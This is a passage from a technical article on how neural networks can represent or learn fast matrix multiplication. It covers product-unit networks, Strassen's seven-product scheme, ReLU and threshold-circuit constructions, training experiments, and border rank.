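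The weights in F turn the last list into the answer. For example, c₁₁ = 15 + 12 − 4 − 21 = 2 and c₂₂ = 15 − 4 + 4 − 5 = 10. The other two entries are c₁₂ = 8 and c₂₁ = 16, which is correct.

The hidden layer multiplies seven pairs of numbers and does nothing else. To run the schoolbook method instead, we add an eighth unit and give every unit a single 1 in each of its three lists. For example, a unit with the lists (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0) multiplies a₁₂ by b₂₁ and adds the result to c₁₁. Both networks use the same kind of unit and differ only in the number of units and the sums before and after them.

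A network with eight units can also run Strassen's method. The eighth unit may have zero weights, or two units may compute the same product and split its output weights between them. The width is therefore only an upper limit on the number of products needed. The weights are also not unique. Doubling a unit's weights on A and halving its weights on B leaves its result unchanged, and changes of basis turn one seven-product scheme into another.

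### The smallest exact width is the tensor rank

The weights of each product unit are the lists u, v and w of one product, which together define a rank-one tensor. A network with r product units therefore multiplies all matrices correctly if and only if these r tensors add up to the matrix-multiplication tensor. The smallest width of an exact network is the rank of that tensor.

The argument holds for any three-way table. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) apply it in *Learning Words in Groups* to tables that describe operations on finite groups. Their version of the product-unit network, the Hadamard model, can represent any table of rank at most m with m units.

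A small set of inputs is enough to test a product-unit network completely. If B is fixed, each output is a weighted sum of A's entries, and if A is fixed, each output is a weighted sum of B's entries. A network that correctly multiplies every pair of matrices with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere therefore correctly multiplies all pairs. There are n⁴ test pairs, or 16 for 2 by 2 matrices and 81 for 3 by 3.

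### Squaring units

Most networks have no product units. An ordinary unit adds the weighted sum from A to the weighted sum from B and applies a fixed function to the total. Shutman and colleagues obtained the Hadamard model from such a network by replacing the fixed function with the product of the two sums.

If the fixed function is squaring, two ordinary units can do the work of one product unit, because

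xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

For the first Strassen product in the example, x is 5 and y is 3, so xy is (8² − 2²)/4 = (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Each product takes two squaring units, so Strassen's method needs 14 units for its seven products, compared with 16 for the schoolbook method's eight.

Some networks of squaring units might need fewer than two units per product, but none can be exact with fewer units than the tensor rank. Each unit squares u + v, where u is a weighted sum of A's entries and v is a weighted sum of B's. The result is u² + 2uv + v², and only the middle term involves both matrices. That term corresponds to one rank-one tensor. In an exact network, the u² and v² terms must cancel overall and the middle terms must add up to AB, which takes at least as many units as the rank. For 2 by 2 matrices, the smallest exact width is therefore between 7 and 14.

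### Approximating a product with ReLU units

The most common fixed function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of flat pieces, within which equal steps in the input produce equal steps in the output. The function xy isn't flat on any region, however small, because it curves like x² when x and y increase together. ReLU networks can therefore only approximate a product.

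In 2017, Dmitry Yarotsky showed how to do this efficiently with many layers. Because of the identity for squaring units, a good approximation of x² is enough. The basic component is a tent-shaped function on the numbers from 0 to 1:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

It rises from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying g to its own output gives two tents side by side, a third application gives four, and each further application doubles their number. Write g₂(x) for g(g(x)), g₃(x) for g(g(g(x))), and so on. The approximation after m steps is

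x² ≈ x − g(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₘ(x)/4ᵐ

This is the zigzag line that touches the curve x² at 2ᵐ + 1 evenly spaced points. For x = 0.3, where the right answer is 0.09, the steps go as follows:

| Steps | Newest tent value | Approximation of 0.3² | Largest error for any x from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.09375 | 0.0039 |
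| 4 | 0.8 | 0.090625 | 0.00098 |

Each step adds a few units and one layer, and it cuts the largest error to a quarter of its previous value. Nine steps bring the error below one millionth. With only one hidden layer, every straight piece of the zigzag needs its own unit, so the same accuracy requires 500 units.

Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco (2026) show in *A theoretical analysis on the resolution of parametric PDEs via Neural Networks* that a complete ReLU network can multiply two numbers between −K and K with an error of at most ε, where ε is less than K²/2, using at most 30 log₂K + 15 log₂(1/ε) + 25 nonzero weights and log₂K + ½ log₂(1/ε) + 5/2 layers. For numbers between −1 and 1 and an error of one millionth, that is at most 323 weights and 12 layers. They also point out that units which apply ReLU and then square the result can compute products exactly, because the outputs of two such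 units, one for t and one for −t, add up to t². Each product takes four of these units, so the seven products in Strassen's method take 28.

### Recursion: stacked layers or one wide layer

A network can imitate Strassen's recursion for larger matrices in two ways. The first, the stacked form, has a layer for each step. The first layer splits the matrices into blocks and forms the seven pairs of block sums. The next layer does the same to each pair. After k levels, there are 7ᵏ pairs of single numbers. One layer of product units multiplies them, and k further layers combine the results back into blocks. Every block at every level uses the same 36 nonzero coefficients from the table of Strassen's weights, so a program can store them once and reuse them.

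All the layers before the product units only add and subtract. Two such layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. We can therefore flatten the stack into one hidden layer of 7ᵏ product units. For 4 by 4 matrices, the flattened network has 49 units. The unit that comes from using p₁ at both levels computes

(a₁₁ + a₂₂ + a₃₃ + a₄₄)(b₁₁ + b₂₂ + b₃₃ + b₄₄)

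and its result enters all four diagonal entries of C.

Flattening keeps the number of products the same but lengthens the sums. Strassen's H, K and F each have 12 nonzero entries. Flattening k levels gives 12ᵏ in each, compared with 8ᵏ for the schoolbook method. In the stacked form, where later sums reuse earlier ones, the combined total for H, K and F is 12(7ᵏ − 4ᵏ).

| Matrices | Product units, schoolbook | Product units, Strassen | Nonzero weights, schoolbook | Nonzero weights, Strassen stacked | Nonzero weights, Strassen flattened |
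|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 8 | 7 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 by 4 | 64 | 49 | 192 | 396 | 432 |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 | 282,475,249 | 3,221,225,472 | 3,377,120,076 | 185,752,092,672 |

At the largest size, the flattened network has about a quarter as many product units as the schoolbook network but 58 times as many connections. The number of connections in the flattened network grows like n^3.585, faster than the n^3 of the schoolbook method. So a single hidden layer can have the fewest products and still require a lot of computation to multiply large matrices. The extra connections hardly matter for the 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 matrices used in most training experiments.

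### ReLU networks built by hand on Strassen's recursion

Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco joined the stacked recursion with ReLU networks that each multiply two numbers. They chose all the weights themselves, without training. At each level, their network has one part that splits the matrices, seven smaller copies of the whole network side by side, and one part that combines the seven results. At the bottom level, each copy is one of the ReLU networks.

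The copies have to work more accurately than the whole. An entry of the answer adds up to four block products, so each may have only a quarter of the permitted error. The block sums can also be twice as large as the original entries. After k levels, the networks at the bottom must handle numbers up to 2ᵏK with an error of at most ε/4ᵏ. If each of them then has M weights, the full network has

7ᵏ(M + 12) − 12·4ᵏ

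For n by n matrices, the number of weights grows like n^(log₂7), apart from a factor that depends on the logarithms of n, K and 1/ε. The number of layers grows only with those logarithms. In earlier ReLU constructions, the number of weights grew like n³.

The stricter accuracy requirement reduces the saving in weights. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices with entries between −1 and 1 and a permitted error of one millionth, each product network in the Strassen version may need 923 weights under the limits above. A schoolbook version adds 1,024 products per entry without forming sums first, so the numbers it multiplies stay small and 473 weights per product are enough. The Strassen version has 26 percent as many product networks as the schoolbook version, but about 52 percent as many weights in total.

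The same design can invert matrices, which was the purpose of the work, since many methods for solving partial differential equations (the PDEs of the title) end with a matrix to invert. If A is small enough, the inverse of I − A is the endless sum I + A + A² + A³ + …, where I is the identity matrix. The network computes the first terms in factored form:

I + A + A² + … + A⁷ = (I + A)(I + A²)(I + A⁴)

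The right-hand side takes four matrix products, while computing the powers one after another takes six. With 1,024 terms, the counts are 18 and 1,022. Romera and Bárcena-Pétisco leave open how small a ReLU network for matrix multiplication can be. Their construction gives an upper limit on the minimum size, but a completely different design might need fewer weights.

### Threshold circuits

The threshold gate, a much older model of a neuron, takes bits as input and outputs 1 if their weighted sum reaches a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, it multiplies two bits. Some experimental chips consist of large numbers of these gates. In *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication*, Parekh, Phillips and colleagues (2018) asked whether threshold gates can multiply N by N matrices in a fixed number of layers with fewer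 than about N³ gates. The answer had been unknown even for matrices of zeros and ones.

The stacked recursion has too many layers for this purpose, because their number grows with log N. The flattened version has few layers, but its sums are too long. The sums of A's or B's entries have up to N terms, and the sums of products that give the entries of C have up to N². A product-unit network can compute a long sum with one row of weights, but a threshold gate outputs only one bit, so adding numbers with threshold gates takes a small circuit.

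Parekh and colleagues found a compromise. Their circuit keeps the intermediate sums from a few selected levels of the recursion and jumps over the others. With a setting d that controls how many levels it keeps, it has 4d + 1 layers. For Strassen's method, the number of gates grows like N to the power of about

2.807 + 1.581 · 0.491ᵈ

apart from factors that grow like powers of log N. With d = 1, the power is 3.58, about the same as for the connections of the fully flattened network. With d = 4, the circuit has 17 layers and the power is 2.90. With d = 6, it has 25 layers and the power is 2.83. If the number of layers may grow like log log N, which is extremely slowly, the power comes down to Strassen's own 2.807. The levels have to be chosen with care, since keeping levels at regular intervals gives a worse result.

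These bounds assume whole numbers with about log N bits and gates that can take any number of inputs. Parekh and colleagues concede that gates with many inputs may be slower or less precise on real hardware, so a fixed number of layers does not guarantee a fixed running time.

### What transformers already multiply

Most language models are transformers, networks that hold a list of numbers for each position in a text and update all the lists layer by layer. Their weights are fixed after training, so most of their multiplications are of a weight by a number that depends on the input. Two parts of a transformer also multiply input-dependent numbers by each other.

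Many recent models use gated layers. Each unit in a gated layer forms two weighted sums of the same input list, passes one through a fixed function and multiplies the result by the other. In 2020, Noam Shazeer compared several versions, including one without the fixed function. That version is a layer of product units. If its input list contains the entries of both A and B, seven of its units can compute Strassen's products exactly, given suitable weights.

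The other is attention, which lets each position draw on information from the others. For every position, the network computes three lists of numbers from the current one: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. If the queries are the rows of a matrix Q and the keys are the rows of a matrix K, the scores are the entries of QKᵀ, and the weighted averages are a second matrix product.

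Both matrix products in attention follow the schoolbook method. Each score is a separate row-times-column sum, so 1,000 positions with queries of 64 numbers take 1,000 · 1,000 · 64 = 64 million multiplications. To compute p₁, Strassen's method first adds the first number of one query to the second number of another, and the attention formula has no such step. Training changes the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, but not the formula that combines them. A chip may still compute QKᵀ by Strassen's method, since the result is the same.

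A transformer might still multiply two given matrices with fewer products. Attention in early layers could collect all the entries at one position, and a gated layer could then form Strassen's sums and multiply them.

### Which networks the lower bound covers

According to Maier, OpenAI's bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions applies to formal arithmetic circuits. Such a circuit computes the entries of AB by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The bound counts only what Go Check Yourself calls "nonlinear gates", so it leaves out additions and multiplications by a fixed weight.

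A product-unit network is a circuit of this kind, with one nonlinear gate per unit. It must therefore have at least n^(9/4)/2 units to be exact for all real matrices, no matter how many layers it has. For n = 1,024, that is 2,965,821 units, about one percent of the number of multiplications in Strassen's method. The same bound applies to networks of squaring units, because squaring a number is a multiplication.

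A single hidden layer in which each unit multiplies a sum from A by a sum from B is subject to the stricter bound for bilinear algorithms, n^(9/4), which is twice the bound for general circuits. The general bound is lower because a general circuit may mix the two matrices in both factors. The product (s + t)(s′ + t′), with s and s′ from A and t and t′ from B, contains both st′ and s′t, so one unit can compute two products that would otherwise need two units. Winograd's 1968 identity uses this.

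ReLU networks and threshold circuits are not arithmetic circuits, since they also make comparisons. With comparisons a network can round numbers and pick out digits, and this is enough to get around the bound. For example, to compute 1·5 + 2·7 with a single multiplication, pack the four numbers into two:

2,001 · 5,007 = 10,019,007

The middle group of digits is 019, so the answer is 19. This method works for any whole numbers of limited size, though longer rows need longer packed numbers. Computing all of AB this way takes n² multiplications, one per entry, which is fewer than n^(9/4)/2 once n exceeds 16, but it requires arithmetic on extremely long numbers.

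The bound applies to a product-unit network with one hidden layer whether it computes AB exactly or approximates it with arbitrarily small error, because exact and approximate schemes have the same exponent. If some fixed error is acceptable, such as one percent on typical matrices, the theorem sets no minimum width.

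## Training networks to multiply 2 by 2 matrices

Researchers have trained product-unit networks with seven units to multiply 2 by 2 matrices since at least 2016. The trained weights are usually long decimals, unlike the zeros and ones in Strassen's table, so comparing the two doesn't show whether a network has learned Strassen's method. For matrices of this size, however, there is a complete test of whether it has.

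### How to recognise Strassen's method

The network must first compute the matrix product exactly. For a product-unit network, it is enough to test the 16 pairs of matrices with a single 1 in each and check that the 64 outputs match the matrix-multiplication tensor. When the weights are decimals, the computer's rounding limits this check to about fifteen digits. A tiny average error on random matrices is weaker evidence, and *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* warns against taking it as proof of exactness.

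*On varieties of optimal algorithms for the computation of bilinear mappings II* (de Groote, 1978) proves that every bilinear algorithm that multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with seven products is Strassen's in a different basis. An exact network with seven product units therefore applies Strassen's formulas to PAQ⁻¹ and QBR⁻¹ for some invertible matrices P, Q and R, up to the order and scale of the products.

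The theorem also explains why the weights differ so much from one run to the next. Chiantini, Ikenmeyer and colleagues (2016) point out in *The geometry of rank decompositions of matrix multiplication I* that algorithms come in families as large as the set of allowed changes of basis. P, Q and R each contribute three free numbers, since multiplying one of them by a constant changes nothing essential. Each of the seven units can also shift scale between its three lists of weights in two independent ways. That makes 9 + 14 = 23 free numbers, so the exact networks form a 23-dimensional surface in the 84-dimensional space of weights. Different random starts can lead to different points on this surface.

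Determinants can identify Strassen's method in any basis. Each of a unit's three lists of weights can be written as a 2 by 2 matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s), whose determinant is ps − qr. In Strassen's scheme, all three lists for p₁ are 1, 0, 0, 1, with determinant 1, while every list for the other six products has determinant zero. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* records this pattern as the type of Strassen's scheme. A change of basis preserves whether a determinant is zero, so every exact seven-unit network must have the same pattern.

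The change of basis can also be found from the other six units. Each of their weight matrices for A is nonzero and has determinant zero, so it is a column times a row. Up to scale, only three different columns and three different rows occur among the six matrices. Three directions in a plane determine a change of basis up to scale, so matching the learned directions with Strassen's gives P, Q and R.

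### When the block test matters

Another test is to replace the numbers in A and B with matrix blocks and keep the trained weights. An exact product-unit network passes automatically, because each of its products has A's entries on the left and B's on the right.

The test becomes informative if a unit can mix entries of A and B within one factor, as a gated layer can when its input contains both matrices. De Groote's theorem does not cover this case. *Partial Homogenization and the Structure of Optimal Algebraic Algorithms* (Spiizer, 2026) classifies the seven-product methods that become possible. Apart from constants and changes of basis, they are Strassen's method, one previously unknown method, a group related to Waksman's refinement of Winograd's identity, and a family with one adjustable number.

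The previously unknown method computes c₂₂ from three of its products:

a₂₁(a₁₂ − a₂₂ + b₁₂) − (a₂₁ + b₂₂)(a₁₂ − a₂₂) + a₁₂b₂₂

Multiplying this out while keeping the order of the factors gives a₂₁b₁₂ + b₂₂a₂₂ − b₂₂a₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. For numbers, the last two terms cancel and the rest is the correct c₂₂, but for blocks they generally don't cancel, and b₂₂a₂₂ is in the wrong order. A network with mixed units could therefore multiply all 2 by 2 matrices of numbers with seven products and still have learned a method that can't be used recursively.

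### Elser's network

In *A network that learns Strassen multiplication*, Elser (2016) trained product-unit networks on examples alone. The network receives the entries of A and B as two lists of numbers, with no indication of which entries share a row or column. Elser used the task to test a training rule called conservative learning. When the network gets an example wrong, the rule changes the weights just enough to make that example right, which should disturb earlier learning as little as possible.

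The rule is easiest to follow for a network without hidden units, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the correct weights are (2, 1) and the current ones are (0, 0). The first example has inputs (0.6, 0.8), whose squares add up to 1, and correct output 2. The smallest correction adds the error times the inputs, 2 · (0.6, 0.8), which gives the weights (1.2, 1.6). The second example has inputs (1, 0) and the same correct output. The network outputs 1.2, an error of 0.8, so the rule adds 0.8 · (1, 0) and the weights become (2, 1.6). The output for the first example is now 2.48 instead of 2, but the distance from the correct weights has fallen from 2.24 to 1 and then to 0.6. Elser showed that in this simple case the distance never increases.

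In a product-unit network, the smallest correction is hard to compute exactly, because the weights before and after the product affect each other. Elser therefore used an approximation that is accurate when the changes are small. Let a, b and c be the entries of A, B and the correct product, with A and B scaled so that the squares of each matrix's entries add up to 1. For each example, the rule goes through these steps:

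1. Compute every unit's weighted sum s from A, its weighted sum t from B and its product p = st, and then the network's outputs.
2. Subtract the outputs from c. This leaves a list of errors, δ, with one number per output.
3. For each unit, multiply the errors by the unit's output weights and add up the results. This number, q, indicates how the unit's product should change.
4. Compute the step size λ. It is the sum of all δ² divided by the total of three sums: all δ² times all p², all (tq)², and all (sq)².
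5. Add λδp to each output weight, λtqa to each weight on an entry of A, and λsqb to each weight on an entry of B.

For example, suppose a single unit has all three weights equal to 1, the inputs are a = b = 1 and the correct output is 1.3. Then s, t and p are 1, δ and q are 0.3, and λ is 0.09/0.27 = 1/3. Each weight rises by 0.1, and the new output is 1.1³ = 1.331, which is slightly too high because the rule ignores how the three changes reinforce one another.

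Step 5 moves the weights in exactly the direction that gradient descent would to reduce the squared error on that example, although Elser derives conservative learning differently and presents it as an alternative to gradient descent. Conservative learning differs in that λ is calculated afresh each time, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the experimenter chooses a step size. Elser did not compare the two methods. In 2026, *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* showed that the special rule isn't necessary. It reported that Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, reached a tiny error in all seven runs with seven units and in none of the seven runs with six.

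Elser drew the starting weights and the matrix entries at random between −1 and 1, and supplied a new pair of matrices at every step. To measure success, Elser compared the network's weights with the matrix-multiplication tensor and took the root-mean-square error over all the tensor's cells. The training did not use this measure.

| Matrices | Product units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 7 | After a few thousand examples, the error shrinks at a steady rate |
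| 2 by 2 | 6 | The error fluctuates indefinitely |
| 3 by 3 | 23 | About 64 percent of 1,000 runs reach an exact method, to within rounding |
| 3 by 3 | 22 | The error falls ever more slowly while the weights grow |

Elser plotted five runs with seven units for 2 by 2 matrices, all successful, but gave no success rate. The runs with six units could not have succeeded, since multiplying 2 by 2 matrices requires at least seven products.

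The 3 by 3 runs took longer, and Elser allowed each one up to 100 million examples, stopping early if the error fell below 10⁻¹⁴. Successful runs typically needed only around 100,000. The 36 percent that failed behaved like the runs with 22 units, which Elser interpreted as approximations that improve only while the weights keep growing. A successful run is also less informative than one for 2 by 2 matrices, since the network may have found any of thousands of different schemes with 23 products.

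### Weights of −1, 0 and 1

For two small matrices, a network with seven product units and decimal weights replaces the usual eight multiplications with seven, but it may also have to multiply by 84 weights, so it doesn't reduce the work. These extra multiplications matter less when the matrix entries are large blocks, because multiplying a block by a number takes little computation compared with multiplying two blocks. Tschannen, Khanna and Anandkumar (2018), in *StrassenNets*, avoided the problem by training a network with ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. Applying them takes only additions and subtractions.

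Gradient descent can't work directly with ternary weights, because it makes small changes and a ternary weight can't take values between 0 and 1. Tschannen and colleagues therefore started with ordinary decimal weights. They generated 100,000 pairs of matrices with random entries between −1 and 1 and trained the network on all of them once. They then made a second pass with rounding switched on and steps a hundred times smaller.

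The rounding threshold for each weight matrix is 0.7 times the average size of its weights, ignoring signs. Weights above the threshold become 1, those below minus the threshold become −1, and the rest become 0. For the weights 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, the average size is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.42, so the result is 1, −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying the rounded weights by a common scale factor, here the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, compensates for their change in size. This factor can be moved elsewhere in the network after training. The network computes its outputs with the rounded weights, but training corrects the unrounded ones, which the computer also stores. Many small corrections can push an unrounded weight across a threshold and change its rounded value.

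The 84 ternary weights have 3⁸⁴ possible settings, about 10⁴⁰. Tschannen and colleagues needed around 25 random starts to get one run whose training error went to zero. Most of the others settled at a positive error. The 2026 runs with decimal weights succeeded reliably, so the difficulty probably comes from the rounding, although those runs also trained for much longer. A decimal network can stop anywhere on the 23-dimensional surface of exact solutions, and most points on that surface are far from a ternary one.

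*StrassenNets* gives one set of weights that the training found, which corresponds to the products below, with cancelling pairs of minus signs left out. The example uses the matrices from the start, with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) for A and (5, 6), (7, 8) for B.

| Product | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₁)(b₁₁ + b₂₁) | 4 · 12 = 48 |
| m₂ | a₂₂b₂₂ | 4 · 8 = 32 |
| m₃ | (a₁₂ + a₂₂ − a₁₁ − a₂₁) b₂₁ | 2 · 7 = 14 |
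| m₄ | (a₁₂ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 1 · 11 = 11 |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₂₁ − a₁₂)(b₁₁ + b₁₂ + b₂₁) | 2 · 18 = 36 |
| m₆ | a₁₂ (b₁₁ + b₁₂ + b₂₁ + b₂₂) | 2 · 26 = 52 |
| m₇ | a₂₁b₁₂ | 3 · 6 = 18 |

The outputs are:

- c₁₁ = m₁ − m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 19
- c₁₂ = m₅ + m₆ − m₁ − m₇ = 22
- c₂₁ = m₃ + m₄ + m₅ − m₇ = 43
- c₂₂ = m₂ + m₇ = 50

Multiplying out the formulas confirms that they hold for all matrices. None of the seven products is one of Strassen's, but the determinants follow the expected pattern. The weights of m₅ on A form a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 0), whose determinant is 1, and its other two lists also have nonzero determinants. The lists of the other six products all have determinant zero, so m₅ corresponds to Strassen's p₁.

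The learned method needs only 15 additions and subtractions, compared with Strassen's 18, if shared sums are computed once. Computed separately, its sums would take 24, but many of them overlap. For example, a₁₁ + a₂₁ occurs in m₁ and m₅, and with the opposite sign in m₃. With sharing, the sums from A take four additions, those from B take four and the outputs take seven. This total is the lowest possible with seven products. Nothing in the training encouraged a low count, and we can't tell from a single solution whether other successful runs would give the same result.

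### The same design in image and language models

The 2 by 2 experiment was a demonstration for a larger project. Tschannen and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of multiplications in ordinary neural networks, because multiplication circuits take up more chip space and use more energy than addition circuits. Most layers in these networks multiply a matrix of weights by a matrix of values that depend on the input. Tschannen and colleagues replaced each of these matrix products with a small product-unit network whose width they could choose.

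The layer's weight matrix corresponds to A and doesn't change after training. Each unit's weighted sum of the entries of A is therefore a fixed number, which training can adjust directly. The layer then adds and subtracts input values using ternary weights, multiplies each resulting sum by its fixed number, and adds and subtracts the products. Because the layer only needs to be good enough for one matrix A and the inputs that actually occur, it can use far fewer products than a method that is exact for all pairs of matrices.

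Tschannen and colleagues tested this on ResNets, a common type of image classifier. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 categories. In some runs they also used distillation, in which the compressed network learns to imitate the outputs of an uncompressed one.

| Network and task | Multiplications removed | Accuracy | Accuracy of the original |
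|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, one product per output channel | 98.96% | 91.24% | 91.25% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, strongest compression | 99.44% | 75.01% | 91.25% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 99.63% | 68.2% | about 70.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, with distillation | 99.70% | 70.4% | about 70.2% |

A language model with convolutional and recurrent layers gave similar results. Tschannen and colleagues removed 99.69 percent of its multiplications, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 3.3 percent. With distillation, several compressed versions did better than the original. Distillation improved the uncompressed model by about as much, so part of that gain came from distillation itself.

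These reductions are far larger than those from Strassen's method, which removes one multiplication in eight per level. Most of the saving comes from the ternary weights, which turn multiplications into additions. Earlier networks with ternary weights had already done this, and Tschannen and colleagues describe them as a special case of their design. The fairest way to measure what the more flexible design adds is therefore to compare networks with the same number of multiplications. On ImageNet, its best version was 7.0 percentage points more accurate than an earlier ternary network. The number of additions rose somewhat in a few configurations, and Tschannen and colleagues left measuring the energy and time saved on real chips to later work.

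### Who chose the number seven

In all the successful 2 by 2 experiments, the researchers fixed the number of products before training. Elser writes that with so few multipliers, "the network is forced to discover the Strassen multiplication rules". The experiments show that training can find Strassen's method from random weights. Testing whether training also favours methods with fewer multiplications would require a network with more units than the minimum.

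Eight units would be enough for a first test, since a network of that size can carry out either the schoolbook method or Strassen's. Neither Elser nor Tschannen and colleagues report a 2 by 2 run with eight or more units, and the 2026 paper's 2 by 2 runs used only six or seven. Its one experiment with a spare unit used 3 by 3 matrices, and five of seven runs with 24 units reached a low error, compared with four of seven with 23. These counts show how often training succeeded, but not whether any of the 24 units was idle.

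Tschannen and colleagues tried to let training determine how many products each layer of their image classifiers should have. They gave the layers more products than they needed and added a penalty on the size of each unit's fixed number, which pushes the numbers of unneeded units towards zero. For the same total number of multiplications, the resulting networks were less accurate than those in which the researchers had set the number of products in proportion to each layer's size.

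## Larger matrices, where a small error need not mean an exact algorithm

With 3 by 3 matrices, a product-unit network's error can shrink towards zero, only because its weights keep growing, without the weights ever describing a correct algorithm. This is possible because some tasks can be approximated arbitrarily closely with fewer products than are needed for an exact answer.

### Two products for a task that needs three

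Suppose a network receives two pairs of numbers, a₁, a₂ and b₁, b₂, and has to return

c₁ = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and c₂ = a₁b₁

Three products are enough to compute both outputs exactly, but two are not. If two products p and q were enough, we could solve for p and q and write each as αc₁ + βc₂. Such a sum contains a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, both with coefficient α, and no a₂b₂. Since p is a product, it also has the form (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂)(t₁b₁ + t₂b₂), so s₁t₂ = α, s₂t₁ = α and s₂t₂ = 0. Multiplying the first two equations gives α² = s₁t₁ · s₂t₂ = 0, so α = 0 and p is a multiple of a₁b₁. The same holds for q, and multiples of a₁b₁ cannot produce c₁.

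Two products can still approximate the answer, by the trick that Strassen's laser method starts from. For a small number ε, compute p = (a₁ + εa₂)(b₁ + εb₂) and q = a₁b₁, and return (p − q)/ε for c₁ and p for c₂. Multiplying out gives

(p − q)/ε = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + εa₂b₂

so the error in c₁ is only εa₂b₂. The error in c₂ also shrinks with ε. Here are the results for a₁ = 1, a₂ = 2, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 4:

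| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| p/ε | 40.8 | 310.08 |
| q/ε | 30 | 300 |
| Their difference (c₁ should be 10) | 10.8 | 10.08 |
| p (c₂ should be 3) | 4.08 | 3.1008 |

As ε shrinks, the difference approaches 10, but the two numbers being subtracted grow without limit. Setting ε to zero would mean dividing by zero.

In tensor notation, let x be the list (1, 0), let y be (0, 1), and let x⊗³ be the rank-one tensor x⊗x⊗x made from three copies of x. The approximation is

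((x + εy)⊗³ − x⊗³)/ε

It has rank two for every nonzero ε, but as ε goes to zero it approaches x⊗x⊗y + x⊗y⊗x + y⊗x⊗x, which has rank three. Mańdziuk (2026), in *Border rank lower bounds beyond weak border apolarity*, notes that this limit is the only rank-three tensor of its size, up to a change of basis. A sequence of rank-two matrices, by contrast, can't have a limit of rank three.

An extra product removes the error. Averaging the approximations of c₁ for ε and −ε cancels the unwanted term and also q. With ε = 1, this gives

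c₁ = ((a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) − (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂))/2

which is (21 − 1)/2 = 10 in the example. Together with a₁b₁, that makes three products. Similar repairs work for any approximate scheme without changing the exponent, as *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016) notes, but a small network with a fixed number of units has no spare products for them.

### Border rank of small matrices

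The border rank of a tensor is the smallest r for which tensors of rank at most r come as close to it as one likes. It can't exceed the rank, and in the example above it is two while the rank is three. For matrix multiplication with real numbers, the limits proved so far are:

| Matrices | Border rank | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 by 3 | 17 to 20 | 19 to 23 |
| 4 by 4 | 29 to 46 | 34 to 48 |

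Joseph Landsberg proved in 2006 that the border rank for multiplying 2 by 2 matrices is seven, so with six products some error remains whatever the weights. The seven training runs with six units in *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* all stopped at a loss between 0.0249 and 0.0296. A network that left out one of the eight schoolbook multiplications but was otherwise correct would have an expected loss of 1/36, or 0.0278.

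In 2011, *New lower bounds for the border rank of matrix multiplication* gave a wider range for 3 by 3 matrices, from 15 to 21. A. V. Smirnov found an approximate scheme with 20 products in 2013. Conner, Harper and Landsberg raised the lower limit to 17 in *New lower bounds for matrix multiplication and det3* (2019), which also contains the first hand-checkable proof of the 2 by 2 result. Mańdziuk obtained the same lower limit by another method, but nobody has improved on it.

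So networks with 20, 21 or 22 product units can multiply 3 by 3 matrices with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error.

### Decomposition weight

The size of individual weights is a poor guide to whether a network is approaching an exact method, because scale can shift between a unit's lists of weights. Decomposition weight avoids this problem by multiplying the lengths of each unit's three lists of weights (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and adding up these products over all units.

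In Strassen's method, the three lists of the product p₁ each have length √2, so p₁ contributes about 2.83. The other six products contribute 2 each, for a total weight of 14.83. The schoolbook method has a weight of 8, although it uses one more product. The approximation with ε has a weight of 20.15 for ε = 0.1 and 200.02 for ε = 0.01.

The relative error measures accuracy in a similar way. It is the length of the difference between the network's tensor and the correct one, divided by the length of the correct one. For the two values of ε, the error is 0.1 and 0.01, and the smaller error takes about ten times the weight.

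*Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* uses the weight to tell when an exact method must exist. For example, if a sequence of networks with r product units has an error that tends to zero while the weight never exceeds 1,000, then there must be an exact method with r multiplications.

1. Rescale each unit so that its three lists have the same length. This changes neither the unit's contribution to the output nor its decomposition weight. No list is now longer than 10, the cube root of 1,000.
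2. All the weights now lie between −10 and 10. An infinite sequence of points in a bounded region always has a subsequence that closes in on some point of the region or its edge.
3. The network's error changes continuously with its weights, so at that point it is zero.

The weights at that point give an exact method with r products. The same argument works for any other limit on the weights, not just 1,000. So if no exact method with r products exists, the error can tend to zero only if some weight grows without limit.

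Weights that keep growing in one training run don't rule out an exact method for the same network. A network with 23 units can implement Laderman's exact method, but it can also approach Smirnov's approximate scheme, with three units unused and its weights growing without limit.

### An early comparison of 22 and 23 products

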